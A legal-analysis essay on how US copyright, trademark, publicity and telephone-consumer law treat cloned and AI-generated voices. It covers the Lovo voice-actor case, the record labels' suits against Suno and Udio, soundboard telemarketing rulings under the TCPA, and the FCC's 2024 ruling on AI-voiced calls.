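Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice-over actors in New York. According to their complaint, as summarized in *Opinion and Order* (Oetken, 2025), anonymous customers on the freelance site Fiverr paid Sage $400 in 2019 and Lehrman $1,200 in 2020 for recordings. Lehrman's customer promised to use his only for academic research, and Sage's said hers were test scripts for internal use. Both customers worked for Lovo, a company that sells synthetic speech. In 2023 the actors heard a podcast with a narrator who sounded just like Lehrman. Lovo was offering his voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman".

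The actors sued Lovo in May 2024, and in July 2025 Judge Paul Oetken dismissed their copyright claim over the cloned voices under section 114(b). The clones spoke words the actors had never recorded, so they consisted of sounds other than those in the recordings. Oetken thought the actors were really asking for copyright in their voices, but copyright covers recordings of a voice, not the voice itself.

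Sage could still sue over an excerpt of her real recording that Lovo had played to investors. Lovo may therefore be liable under copyright law for replaying a few of her words, but not for selling a clone of her voice that can say anything. The claim over training also failed at first, because the complaint didn't explain what training was. Oetken let the actors revise it. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Lovo asked him to dismiss the new version too, and no ruling on that request had been reported by early December 2026.

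The actors also relied on federal trademark law, which celebrities use against false endorsements. Oetken accepted that a voice could sometimes work like a trademark, but reasoned that these actors sold their voices as the product. He compared the voices to photographs of the baseball player Babe Ruth in a calendar. An appeals court had held that those pictures showed what was in the calendar, not who had made it. The actors' false-advertising claim also failed, because Lovo had openly marketed the voices as clones. Their claims for fraud, conversion, unjust enrichment and unfair competition failed too.

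Three sets of claims survived besides Sage's, including one for breach of the promises made on Fiverr and one under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which bar the use of a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Oetken turned to this law because it protects a person's identity, while copyright protects works and trademark law protects signs of where goods come from. Lovo argued that the law must not cover digital replicas of living people, because the legislature had passed a separate rule on "digital replicas" of dead performers in 2021. The judge replied that New York's highest court had already ruled that a computer-generated image could be a person's portrait, so the living needed no new rule.

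Cloning weakened Lovo's defence that the actors had sued too late. The one-year limit normally runs from first publication, but republication restarts it. Lovo's system kept producing new clips, unlike an old advertisement with a fixed photograph, so Oetken thought the actors might be able to show republication.

The remaining claim was that Lovo had deceived consumers. Lovo had promised its subscribers full commercial rights in the voices, although New York law could make the subscribers liable for using them. The subscribers were getting a less valuable product than Lovo had advertised, and the actors could sue as competitors who had lost customers to Lovo. A court can rule on that claim without deciding whether a clone is a copy or an imitation.

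Law professor Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, calls the opinion "a useful map" but hints at disagreement with some details. The opinion's weakest part is its treatment of the word "independent". Oetken relied on an earlier ruling that even very good mimicry is lawful without "actual copying", but did not explain why a clone built from an actor's recordings counts as independent of them. He relied mainly on the fact that the clones say different words from the recordings, which is enough for these clones but might not be for others.

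### The suits against Suno and Udio

In June 2024 the major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and a rival music generator, Udio, mainly over the copying that went into training. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* reports that the labels do not claim the generated songs infringe unless those songs recapture their actual recordings. This limit looks like a concession to section 114(b), and Crowell & Moring's *Copyright law's nuances pose challenges to AI music suits* notes that the defendants have emphasized it.

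The labels' lawyers typed the lyrics of "Johnny B. Goode" into Suno and got something like the song. Suno answered that there were "countless other recordings of the song", so the result did not show that it had trained on Universal's, according to Music Business Worldwide's *As Suno and Udio admit training AI with unlicensed music*. That is a fair point about the tune and the words, but it would be much less persuasive if the output also reproduced the original recording's particular guitar tone, timing and mistakes.

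In a separate case brought by the country singer Tony Justice, Suno (2025) argued that under section 114(b) a generated song can infringe a recording only if it contains a sample of that recording. On this reading, even a song that sounded identical would be lawful, and Suno says its system generates only new sounds. The company cited Oetken's ruling in Lovo, but its argument goes further. Oetken expressly left open the case of a clone that generates a perfect copy of a recording, words included. He also cited a decision that converting a CD to MP3 files is copying, even though the files are not identical to the disc.

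If a model has memorised a recording and can play it back, its output seems more like an MP3 of the recording than a cover band's performance. Reproducing the recording through the model's weights fits a natural reading of "indirectly recapture". If the model has learned only what a kind of singer sounds like, its output is closer to the cover band's. Which of these happened is hard to prove, because outputs produced either way could sound equally close to the original.

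On 20 August 2026, Judge Dennis Saylor let Justice's claim over generated songs proceed. The complaint identified no output that resembled Justice's own songs, but it listed about 100 that resembled other people's, and Saylor thought it plausible that Suno had produced similar copies of Justice's. Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026) and Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno* report that he ruled on how specific the complaint had to be, not on section 114(b). Justice and the other plaintiffs own compositions as well as recordings, and section 114(b) does not limit rights in compositions, so the claim might have survived even if Suno is right about that section. MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein in New York dismissed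 independent musicians' claim against Udio over derivative works, with permission to amend it.

Section 114(b) does not excuse the copies made in training, so the labels' main case depends on fair use, where the section may also matter. Courts ask whether the use harms the market for the original, and Judge Chhabria has suggested that a flood of generated works could count as harm even if none of them copies anything. Judge Alsup disagreed, reasoning that the Copyright Act does not protect authors from competition, and National Law Review notes that Chhabria's remarks carry no precedential weight. For recordings, Suno can add that Congress specifically allowed competition from sound-alikes. The labels can reasonably answer that Congress allowed people to compete by making their own recordings, not by copying the old ones first.

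No court was reported to have decided that question by early December 2026. Warner settled with both companies in November 2025 and agreed to license its music to Suno. Universal has also settled with Udio, according to Martin Cid Magazine's *Udio admits in court it scraped audio*, while Sony has continued to litigate. Hellerstein ruled in April 2026 that Sony could pursue a claim that Udio evaded YouTube's barriers against downloading, and Saylor allowed a similar claim against Suno that August. These claims also concern how the companies got the recordings, so they avoid the argument about imitation.

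Universal and Sony filed a second suit against Suno on 18 September 2026, covering 60,202 recordings in addition to the 560 in the first (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026). On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the new suit until it rules on fair use in the first (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026).

### Rights in a person's voice

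A singer may often want to stop the imitation itself, and the better-known precedent for that is *Midler v. Ford* (1988). Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler for a car commercial. When she declined, it hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The agency had permission to use the song, and section 114(b) allowed the imitation. The Ninth Circuit still held that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product was a wrong under California law. It reasoned that copyright does not cover a voice, because a voice is not fixed, but that a voice is "one of the most palpable ways identity is manifested", a line that Oetken quotes.

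Midler's claim relied on California law and required her to be famous. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 covers anyone's voice, and its definition of voice includes simulations. The first prominent test of the Act does not involve AI. In November 2025, Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola over an advertisement for which an agency had hired a Cash tribute singer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash's Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025). The question under the Act is whether listeners would identify the voice as Cash's, regardless of whether a singer or a computer produced it.

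Jason Isbell and David Lowery filed a class action against Suno in September 2026 under the publicity laws of Illinois, New York, California and other states, which protect people against commercial use of their identity. As FindLaw explains, the case does not depend on Suno having reproduced any particular recording. The musicians also argue that a record company's licence to use a recording does not include the performer's identity (Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno*). If that is right, Suno's deals with record companies do not cover the voices of performers who have not agreed separately. The holders of rights in Elvis Presley's music sued Suno in November, and Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno*, reports that they too allege unlawful replication of his voice.

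Deception law can help when the public is misled. Fans of Michael Jackson suspected that an impersonator had sung some tracks on a 2010 album, and one of them sued. D.C. Bar's *The Sound of AI* reports that the California Supreme Court held that Sony's statements about the album's authenticity could be actionable. This protects buyers from false labels, but it doesn't help a singer whose imitator discloses the imitation.

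The proposed federal NO FAKES Act would create a national right over "digital replicas", meaning highly realistic computer-generated versions of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. The right would continue after the person's death. The bill's sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on it the next month. The performers suing Suno in September 2026 were still relying on state law. If the bill is not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

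### The objection from free expression

Because voices are not unique, an overly broad right in a voice would let one person stop another from speaking or singing naturally. Oetken made this point against the actors' trademark claim. He saw no reason why their theory would not also let Lehrman or Sage sue a newcomer to the trade who happened to sound like them. He was also uneasy about rights in identity that people can sell. In one case, the explorer Jacques Cousteau had assigned his rights to a society, which successfully sued his granddaughter for using his name and likeness in her business. Impressionists, satirists and makers of biographical films also have an interest in how broad such rights are.

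Defenders of these laws reply that taking someone's identity, which the laws forbid, is different from resembling that person. A newcomer whose voice is similar to Lehrman's is not pretending to be him. New York's law covers only advertising and trade, and courts have declined to apply it to news and matters of public interest. The NO FAKES bill has exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody, and Tennessee's law exempts similar uses to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

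This reply works well for a car commercial but less well for a comic song in a cloned voice sold on a streaming service, because the song is both trade and expression. The Tennessee exemption gives little guidance on such songs, since it leaves judges to decide what the First Amendment protects. Oetken's ruling does not settle the point either, because Lovo raised no First Amendment defence.

A second objection is that state laws take back a freedom that Congress deliberately left open in 1971. But Congress was limiting what record companies could own, which does not by itself mean that performers have no claim to their own identities. The objection is stronger in the Cash case, because the tribute singer was using his own voice and banning his performance restricts how a person may sing. A ban on cloning Cash's voice would not restrict anyone's singing. The NO FAKES bill covers only computer-generated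 replicas, so it would keep a distinction between human and machine that the Tennessee law drops. Keeping that distinction seems sensible on free-expression grounds.

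## Calls in which a live agent plays recorded clips

American telephone law has treated recorded and live voices differently since 1991, long before AI voice cloning. Its first hard cases involved ordinary recordings, in calls where a live agent chose which clip to play next and pressed a button instead of speaking.

### The ban on artificial and prerecorded voices

The TCPA words its restrictions on these voices slightly differently for mobile and home lines. Callers to mobile phones may not use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the called person's prior consent, except in an emergency. For home lines, the text on govinfo makes it unlawful to start a call "using an artificial or prerecorded voice to deliver a message" without consent. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the rules under the Act, has largely limited the home-line ban to telemarketing, but it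 requires telemarketers to get consent in writing.

Anyone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500 or their actual loss, whichever is larger, and a judge may triple the award if the caller acted knowingly or wilfully. Few people lose $500 from a phone call, so the fixed sum makes a lawsuit worth bringing. A company that plays one recording to 10,000 people risks owing $5 million.

The Act defines "automatic telephone dialing system" and "telephone solicitation" but not "artificial" or "prerecorded". The Senate committee behind the bill complained of machines that filled answering-machine tapes and held the line open after the customer had hung up. It was picturing a tape that played from start to finish with nobody listening on the caller's end.

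### How a soundboard call works

In a soundboard call, also known in the trade as avatar technology, a live agent listens to the customer and responds by playing recorded clips. *Braver v. NorthStar Alarm Services* (2019), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma, involved one such system. Yodel Technologies, a telemarketing company, was looking for customers for NorthStar, which sells home security systems. Yodel's software dialled numbers from a marketing list. When it detected that a likely customer had answered, it passed the call to an agent in India, who pressed a button to play the first clip in a script: "Hello this is Amy, I am security advisor, can you hear me okay?" The agent listened to the reply and pressed the next button. If the customer seemed promising, the agent transferred the call to NorthStar, or NorthStar called back later.

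Many soundboards also hold clips that answer common questions, and they let the agent break in and speak. Troutman reports in *What is a Prerecorded Call under the TCPA?* that the industry defends soundboards on the grounds that customers hear a voice they can easily understand and agents cannot depart from the script. Soundboards are also commercially attractive because an agent who doesn't have to talk can handle several calls at once.

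Such a call is hard to classify as human or machine. The agent chose each clip after hearing the customer and could sense the customer's irritation, and a machine in 1991 could do neither. But unless the agent broke in, every word the customer heard was recorded.

### The Federal Trade Commission changes its mind

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a separate telemarketing rule, which since 2009 has barred sales calls that deliver "a prerecorded message" to people who have not agreed in writing to receive them. Shortly before the ban took effect, a company called Call Assistant asked whether it covered soundboards. Lois Greisman, a senior FTC official, replied on 11 September 2009 that it did not. She distinguished soundboard calls from ordinary recorded calls, which had no live agent "who controls the content and continuity of what is said".

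Telemarketers built businesses on that answer. According to *Soundboard Association v. U.S. Federal Trade Commission* (2017), a ruling of the federal trial court in Washington, the FTC then began to receive more complaints. Customers were getting replies that did not fit their questions, live agents were not stepping in, and some agents were running more than one call at a time. After meeting trade groups, FTC staff withdrew the 2009 letter on 10 November 2016 and gave the industry six months to adjust.

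The staff cited both the abuses and the plain wording of the rule, but these reasons do not fit together perfectly. The abuses are irrelevant if a soundboard call delivers a prerecorded message simply because it plays recordings. If the abuses do matter, a careful company whose agents handled one call at a time might still deserve the 2009 answer. The staff's conclusion covered all outbound soundboard sales calls, so it rested mainly on the wording.

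The Soundboard Association, a trade group, sued in January 2017. It argued that the FTC should have consulted the public before changing its position. It also argued that the rule restricted speech according to its content, because charities could play recordings to past donors without written consent but not to new ones. Judge Amit Mehta rejected both arguments. He held that the letter merely interpreted an existing rule, and that the donor exemption depended on who received the call, not on what the caller said.

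The D.C. Circuit decided the case on a different ground in April 2018. According to Justia's summary of *Soundboard Association v. FTC* (2018), the letter gave only the staff's opinion and was not a final agency action, so the association could not challenge it in court. JD Supra (2019) is right that the FTC's interpretation "held up on appeal" only in the sense that the letter survived. The appeals court never decided whether the staff had read the rule correctly.

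### Braver's call

On 26 August 2016, Robert Braver answered his home telephone and heard one of Yodel's recordings. When he asked which company was calling, the recorded voice asked whether he was a US citizen. He said yes and repeated his question, and the voice asked whether his home had at least two bedrooms. Later he explained at some length that he did not understand the supposed problem with false alarms in his neighbourhood. The voice replied, "That's fine," and asked whether he had a security system.

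Yodel made 77,912,856 soundboard calls for NorthStar in 2016, which brought in roughly 150 customers, or about one for every 520,000 calls. Most of those calls probably reached nobody. Braver's expert counted only 252,765 calls, to 239,630 people, that fit the definition of Braver's class and had certainly played a recording. At $500 per call, damages would still come to about $126 million.

The companies admitted that they had no consent and that the calls were telemarketing. Their main defence relied on the words "to deliver a message". They argued that a soundboard plays many short clips in an exchange with the customer, so it delivers several messages rather than one. Judge Stephen Friot rejected this argument in July 2019. Under a general federal statute, singular words normally include the plural, and he thought ordinary English supported the same reading. Someone who asks whether there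 was a thunderstorm yesterday should be told "yes" even if there were two.

NorthStar and Yodel had a better argument based on another part of the Act, which requires every recorded message to begin by identifying the caller. If each clip is a message, an agent would have to play the identification before every clip. Friot agreed that this would be absurd, but replied only that Congress is entitled to some flexibility of language. He might more simply have treated all the clips in a call as one message, which would also have answered the argument about the plural.

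Yodel asked Friot to reconsider, and in November 2019 he changed one sentence. A footnote had said that soundboard calls could interact with customers only in preprogrammed ways, and he limited it to Braver's call. In the new order in *Braver v. NorthStar Alarm Services*, he called the footnote immaterial because Yodel had broken the law by opening each call with a recording that the customer had not agreed to hear, however well the agent kept up the conversation afterwards. The National Law Review's *TCPA Compliance Attorney on Soundboard Technology Ruling* (2019) took the earlier order to mean that a soundboard call is unlawful when its interaction is preprogrammed and meaningless.

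He also denied having banned soundboards altogether. A telemarketer could still use one with people who had consented.

### "Recorded in advance"

A cruise company tried a different reading a few months later. Garmisa (2020) reports in *Third party junk caller found liable* that a company in India had used recorded speech to offer "free" Bahamas cruises on behalf of Consolidated World Travel, which traded as Holiday Cruise Line. In a complaint in a related suit, *Bakov et al v. Consolidated Travel Holdings Group, Inc. et al* (2019), one woman alleged that her call opened with a recorded "Jennifer" who, like Yodel's "Amy", asked whether the woman could hear her okay. This question suits a recording because nearly everyone gives the same answer.

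In December 2019, Judge Harry Leinenweber of the federal court in Chicago ruled for the people who had received the calls in *Bakov v. Consolidated World Travel*. The company had argued that the TCPA covers only "a single, monolithic message" sent to many people without variation. That fairly describes the calls Congress was worried about, but the Act does not contain those words. Leinenweber relied on the Webster's definition of "prerecorded", "recorded in advance", which the clips met. He reasoned that Congress had given special definitions to other terms in the Act, so by leaving this one undefined it must have meant the ordinary sense.

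Leinenweber also found the violation wilful because the company knew its contractor was making the calls intentionally, even if it did not know they were illegal. The plaintiffs' lawyers, Bursor & Fisher (2019), announced that each call was now worth $1,500. JD Supra objects that this standard leaves almost no difference between ordinary and wilful violations. The objection seems right, since telemarketing campaigns are always intentional.

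### The FCC's ruling

NorthStar and Yodel had meanwhile asked the FCC to rule that the TCPA did not cover soundboard calls. Yodel also asked the FCC to excuse its past calls. The agency's Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau rejected both companies' requests on 18 December 2020. Its ruling, as quoted in *FCC Declaratory Ruling Reaffirms Consent Standards for Soundboard Technology*, applies "even if a live agent controls the initial artificial or prerecorded voice message".

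JD Supra's *New Year, New Rules* quotes the bureau's reply to the companies, which had described soundboard calls as the functional equivalent of a conversation between two people. The bureau said the Act makes no exception for functional equivalents or for calls in which a human selects the recording. It added that agents routinely monitored several calls at once, rarely spoke, and sometimes played clips that made no sense to the customer. The ruling concerned home lines, but Mintz's *TCPA Regulatory Update* (2021) points out that the ban on calls to mobile phones uses the same phrase. The argument about "a message" would not help a caller there, because the mobile ban doesn't contain those words.

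The prevailing test therefore depends on what the called person heard, not on whether a human controlled the call. If the call opened with a prerecorded voice and the person had not consented, the call was unlawful, even if the person did not notice the recording.

The test the courts adopted is much easier to apply than the one in the 2009 letter. To decide whether a human was controlling the call under the letter's test, a court would have to find out how many calls each agent was handling at once and how well the clips fitted the customer's questions, perhaps for each of 252,765 calls. It would also have to consider the software. Yodel advertised that its system used artificial intelligence to "surface the best responses", according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Prolific robocaller Yodel Technologies seeks exemption* (2019), a press release from a consumer group that opposed Yodel's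 petition. An agent who accepts every suggestion controls the call only in name, and the court would have to decide at what point that happens.

### The industry's objection

Telemarketers thought the courts had overlooked the law's purpose. In its petition to the FCC, the soundboard company stressed that a live operator was on every call and could respond when the customer objected, so nobody had to choose between listening to an uninterrupted recording and hanging up. A careful soundboard operator does avoid much of what the Senate committee complained about. Friot answered that the Act's words are clear and contain no exception for calls with human interaction, so its history could not narrow them. This is a strong reading of the text, but it means the ban may cover some calls that Congress had little reason to dislike. The dialling software, not the soundboard, accounts for most of the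 78 million calls, and it could have connected customers to agents who spoke for themselves.

The companies also relied on *Moser v. FCC*, a 1995 decision in which the Ninth Circuit upheld the home-line ban against a First Amendment challenge. The court noted that callers could still use recordings if a live speaker introduced them, and Yodel said its agents did that. Friot replied that a live agent who presses a button has not introduced the recording. On his reading, an agent could lawfully say hello, ask permission to play a recording, and then play it. This is a sensible rule because the customer can refuse before the recording starts.

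Yodel's complaint that it had relied on the 2009 letter was more sympathetic. It stopped working for NorthStar in October 2016, and the FTC staff did not withdraw the letter until that November. But the letter interpreted the FTC's rule, not the TCPA, and the staff's views did not bind even the FTC. There is also some doubt about how much the letter mattered to Yodel, which had wrongly told NorthStar in an email that the TCPA covered mobile phones and not landlines.

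Finally, the industry worried that the test would catch harmless recordings, such as hold music or a notice that the company may monitor the call. Friot thought this unlikely, since the home-line ban applies only to telemarketing. His answer does not cover mobile phones, where the ban is wider. Troutman reported in September 2019 that a court had just treated a recording asking the customer to hold for an important message as a prerecorded call.

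Later judges have followed Braver and Bakov with little further argument. Cozen O'Connor's *Callers Beware* (2022) describes an Illinois judge who admitted being unfamiliar with soundboards and relied on the two decisions. A court in Washington State, in a case against the online pharmacy PillPack, implied that a company might be liable unless it could show that it had used "live voice exclusively". That is stricter than Friot's ruling, which left room for recordings that a live speaker introduces. These are all trial-court rulings, so other courts may find them persuasive but need not follow them.

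NorthStar and Yodel had also asked what would happen to a disabled person who makes sales calls through a voice generator. Such a caller composes every sentence, and only the sound is synthetic. Friot did not decide the point, because Yodel's voices were prerecorded and not artificial. Leinenweber's dictionary definition does not cover generated speech, since nobody has recorded it in advance. A ban on such a voice therefore has to rest on the word "artificial", which the FCC used in 2024 when it applied the TCPA to AI-generated voices.

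## Telephone calls with generated voices

Unlike a soundboard call, a call by an AI agent has no person running the conversation and no prerecorded words. The courts that ruled against soundboards relied on the recordings, so their reasoning does not settle how to treat the internet company's agent, which generated its pitch about films only after the customer mentioned her father.

Judges had also had little reason to think about the TCPA's other word, "artificial", while the machines that made calls mostly played tapes.

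### The 2024 ruling

In February 2024, a few weeks after voters in New Hampshire received calls imitating President Biden, the Federal Communications Commission ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are artificial. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) explains that this is "because a person is not speaking them". The ruling covers both invented voices and clones of real people. If an AI system plays recordings, the call uses a prerecorded voice. The usual consent and identification requirements apply in either case.

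The commissioners also refused to exempt technologies that "purport to provide the equivalent of a live agent", much as the agency's staff had refused the soundboard companies in 2020. They presented the new ruling as an application of the old one. The rulings rest on different parts of the Act's wording but are consistent, since in both kinds of call nobody is speaking the words when the customer hears them.

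An AI agent that listens and answers is less irritating than the recorded messages of 1991, and the commissioners conceded that some people might not mind such calls, but replied that those people can consent. That seems a good answer for ordinary businesses. The ruling was also meant to deter fraud, such as calls that use a cloned voice to persuade someone that a relative needs money, and the case for it is weaker there. The agency thought a consent rule would at least teach people to be cautious about calls they had not agreed to, but someone who believes she is talking to her grandson does not know that the rule applies. Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the agency, gave the better reason that state attorneys general could now sue the callers under the TCPA.

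The ruling had little legal support. The agency cited a 2023 Ninth Circuit decision, *Trim v. Reward Zone*, which described an artificial voice as including a humanlike sound "originated by artificial intelligence". But *Trim* was about text messages that made no sound, so the judges did not need to decide what an artificial voice was. Nobody who commented on the agency's plans opposed its conclusion, so the commissioners never had to answer a serious argument against it.

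### After McLaughlin

Until 2025, many trial judges would have treated the ruling as binding. The Hobbs Act, a federal statute, sends challenges to FCC orders directly to the appeals courts, and many judges took this to mean that a trial court could not disagree with an order in an ordinary lawsuit. In June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected that view by six votes to three in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, a dispute over faxes. The Court had already told judges in *Loper Bright* not to defer to agencies about what statutes mean. After *McLaughlin*, district judges must likewise interpret the Telephone Consumer Protection Act themselves, while giving the FCC's view "appropriate respect".

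A company sued over its AI agent can therefore argue the point afresh. Its best argument is that speech composed during the call is not "prerecorded", at least as Judge Leinenweber defined the word in the cruise company's case. TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin*, a post on a blog for lawyers who defend companies in these cases, calls this argument plausible but useless, because the Act bars an artificial *or* prerecorded voice. The post argues that persuading a judge that something called artificial intelligence is not artificial would be nearly impossible.

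The conclusion is probably right, but the name "artificial intelligence" is a poor reason for it. Researchers gave their field that name in the 1950s, which is no evidence of what Congress meant by an artificial voice in 1991. The ordinary meaning of "voice" is a better guide. In *Trim*, the Ninth Circuit relied on dictionaries from the period, which defined a voice as a sound from the human larynx. On that definition alone, synthetic speech would not be a voice, but then no voice could be artificial and the word "artificial" would have no meaning in the statute. The phrase "artificial voice" must therefore cover sounds that imitate a human voice but come from something else, which fairly describes generated speech.

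The company could still appeal to the law's purpose. The Senate committee had complained of machines that could not interact with customers and did not hang up when customers did, and a good AI agent has neither fault. Judge Friot rejected a similar argument about soundboards because he thought the words of the Act were clear. The committee's other worry, about how many calls a machine could make, applies to AI agents at least as strongly as it did to tapes.

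As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided, on its own reading of the Act, whether a generated voice is artificial. The Ninth Circuit has re-examined another of the FCC's readings, that a text message is a "call". It deferred to that view in 2009, but in *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (2026) it reached the same answer without deferring. Dictionaries defined a call as an attempt to communicate by telephone, and a text usually interrupts its recipient with a sound or vibration, much as a ringing telephone does. A judge who took the same approach to generated voices, starting with dictionaries and then checking the result against the Act's concern for privacy, would probably agree with the FCC that they are artificial.

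### Typed words

Courts treat text messages and spoken calls very differently, even though the same language model can generate both. Clarence Risher received texts from a chatbot used by Adecco, a recruitment company. Manatt's *Chatbot Not a ‘Voice’ for TCPA Purposes, California Federal Court Holds* quotes the first one, which introduced the chatbot as "Mya from Adecco" and asked whether he had a minute to chat. Risher admitted that the texts made no sound, but argued that they had a metaphorical voice because Adecco meant the chatbot to seem like a person in conversation. He added that Congress had wanted to stop automated mass messaging, audible or not. In 2022 the court called this position not frivolous but dismissed his claim because the Act's wording did not cover it, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Court Finds Text Messages From a Chatbot Do Not Constitute*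 (2022).

*Trim* confirmed the next year that a voice has to be audible. The point came up again in a Texas suit over two "pre-recorded text messages", which the judge dismissed in June 2026. TCPAWorld's *Case Dismissed* (2026) notes that the plaintiff had no lawyer and did not respond to the company's motion, so the decision adds little.

Risher was right that a chatbot can reach just as many people by text as by voice. But he would have had a much better claim if Adecco had telephoned him and used a speech model to read Mya's sentences aloud, because the ban on artificial voices covers conversations with machines only when they are spoken.

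### The shrinking autodialler

Congress dealt with unwanted texts and mass dialling mainly through a different category, the "automatic telephone dialing system" or autodialler. The TCPA bars callers from using one to reach mobile phones without consent, whatever kind of voice is on the line. *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), which arose from login alerts Facebook sent to Noah Duguid, who had no Facebook account, made this category much smaller. The Supreme Court held that equipment counts as an autodialler only if it uses a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers it calls. This generally excludes systems that call a stored list of particular people's numbers.

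The justices thought a broader reading would take a "chainsaw" to a problem that Congress meant to treat more delicately. Lower courts still quote the line. TCPAWorld's *Delta Sticks the Landing TCPA Suit Dismissed at the Gate* (2026) describes a case in which a man texted Delta Air Lines, kept replying to its automated answers, and then sued over them. The court dismissed his claim.

Sellers usually call from lists, so after *Duguid* an AI agent's call often requires consent under this part of the Act only because of its voice. The ban on artificial or prerecorded voices is separate from the ban on autodiallers. National Law Review describes a New Jersey case in which the defendant argued in May 2026 that the plaintiff had no claim because the defendant had not used an autodialler. The court held that a claim about an artificial or prerecorded voice does not require one.

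The autodialler rules raise a question similar to the one about soundboard agents. Some companies send mass texts through systems in which an employee clicks "send" for each message. In May 2026 Joe Shields asked the FCC to declare that such a system is an autodialler when a "perfunctory human being" does nothing but click, thousands of times an hour. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) invited comments on this request. Even if the agency agreed with Shields, he would probably gain little in court, because judges would still apply *Duguid*, which depends on where the numbers come from and not on who clicks.

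### Calls that begin with a person

*Howard* also limits which calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice the Act prohibits. On 24 October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, the Republican National Committee texted Jacob Howard a message from Ivanka Trump with a video attached. The video downloaded automatically but would not play until he tapped it. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the text was a call and that the video contained an artificial or prerecorded voice, but it ruled against Howard on 13 January 2026. The Act makes it unlawful to "make" or "initiate" a call using such a voice. The majority read both verbs as describing how a call begins, and this call began without a voice.

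Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had supported Howard in court, accused the majority of inventing an exemption (*Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents “Choose to Listen” Exemption* (2026)). *Massive Holding Ninth Circuit Appears to Confirm SMS Messages Are Calls* (2026), on the defence lawyers' blog TCPAWorld, describes the ruling as intuitive but hard to reconcile with cases that treat prerecorded voicemails as calls, since people choose to play those too. One possible distinction is that a machine leaving a voicemail plays its recording as soon as the mailbox answers, so the voice is part of how the caller makes the call, even if the customer hears it later.

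For AI agents, *Howard* matters more for calls that a person starts. If an employee of the internet company dials the customer, says hello, and then hands her over to the AI agent, the call did not begin with an artificial voice, so under the Ninth Circuit's reading it may be lawful even without her consent. According to JD Supra's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call*, an Illinois federal court took a similar view of a recording that played partway through a live operator's call, reading "make any call" as referring to dialling or placing the call. The FCC's ruling does not close this gap, since it too refers to calls that the caller "initiates" with an artificial voice.

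The gap may be narrower than it looks. The PillPack court suggested that only calls made entirely with a live voice are safe. A company that used a live greeting before switching to a generated voice would also need a person for every call, which gives up much of the saving. But an employee who says only one sentence can start many more calls than one who has to finish them, and the customer might not notice that the speaker had changed. Friot's version of the rule, in which the live agent asks permission before playing anything, protects the customer much better than a greeting would.

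A company whose AI agent only answers calls needs no consent under these provisions, because the customer placed the call.

### How people show that a voice was not live

A plaintiff has to allege facts that make it plausible that the voice was artificial or recorded. In the recent cases, plaintiffs have mostly done this by pointing out that several messages were the same.

In June 2026 a federal judge in Kansas, Holly Teeter, refused to dismiss Matthew Mayhew's suit against Home Care Pulse. Mayhew had received generic, nearly identical voicemails, some cut off mid-sentence, and TCPAWorld's *Same Message. Same Number. Same Results* (2026) reports that this was enough to suggest a recording. Edward Newman's complaint against Abstrakt Marketing, a company that finds sales leads, survived partly because Abstrakt advertised "voicemail drops" on its website (Iryna, *Denied!*, 2026). In *Blair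 v. Assurance IQ*, the plaintiff received three calls at exactly the same time on three separate days, each with the same vague sales pitch. According to Manatt's *Timing, Content and ‘Unnatural’ Voice Allegations Keep TCPA Suit Alive*, the judge noted that the plaintiff might have described the tone and cadence of the voice more fully, but let the claim go ahead. The plaintiff lost his claim to triple damages because he had not alleged that the company acted knowingly or wilfully.

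These hurdles are rightly low, because only the caller knows for certain what equipment it used. But the clues work best for identifying recordings. An AI agent can word each message differently and mention the customer's name and town, so two messages from it need not match. Its voice may also sound natural. The more the agent resembles a person, the less a customer can say in a complaint beyond her suspicion that it was a machine. Her best evidence may be the company's advertising or an admission by the agent.

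### Disclosure

A duty to disclose would remove most of that difficulty. In August 2024 the FCC proposed that companies asking people to agree to automated calls should have to tell them that these might include AI-generated calls, and disclose the technology again at the start of each call. The agency also asked whether a special tone or an icon on the phone's screen would work, and whether people should be able to refuse AI calls while still accepting recorded ones.

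The proposed definition of an "AI-generated call" covers any outbound call that uses "computational technology or other machine learning" to process language and produce a voice or text. Read literally, it might include a dentist's reminder read by an old speech synthesizer. The agency recognised the risk of such a broad definition and asked whether it needed one, since it had already held generated voices to be artificial. The definition also includes texts, but the agency would apply the disclosure duty only to those sent with an autodialler. After *Duguid*, hardly any texts meet that condition, so the duty would usually not apply to a chatbot like Mya.

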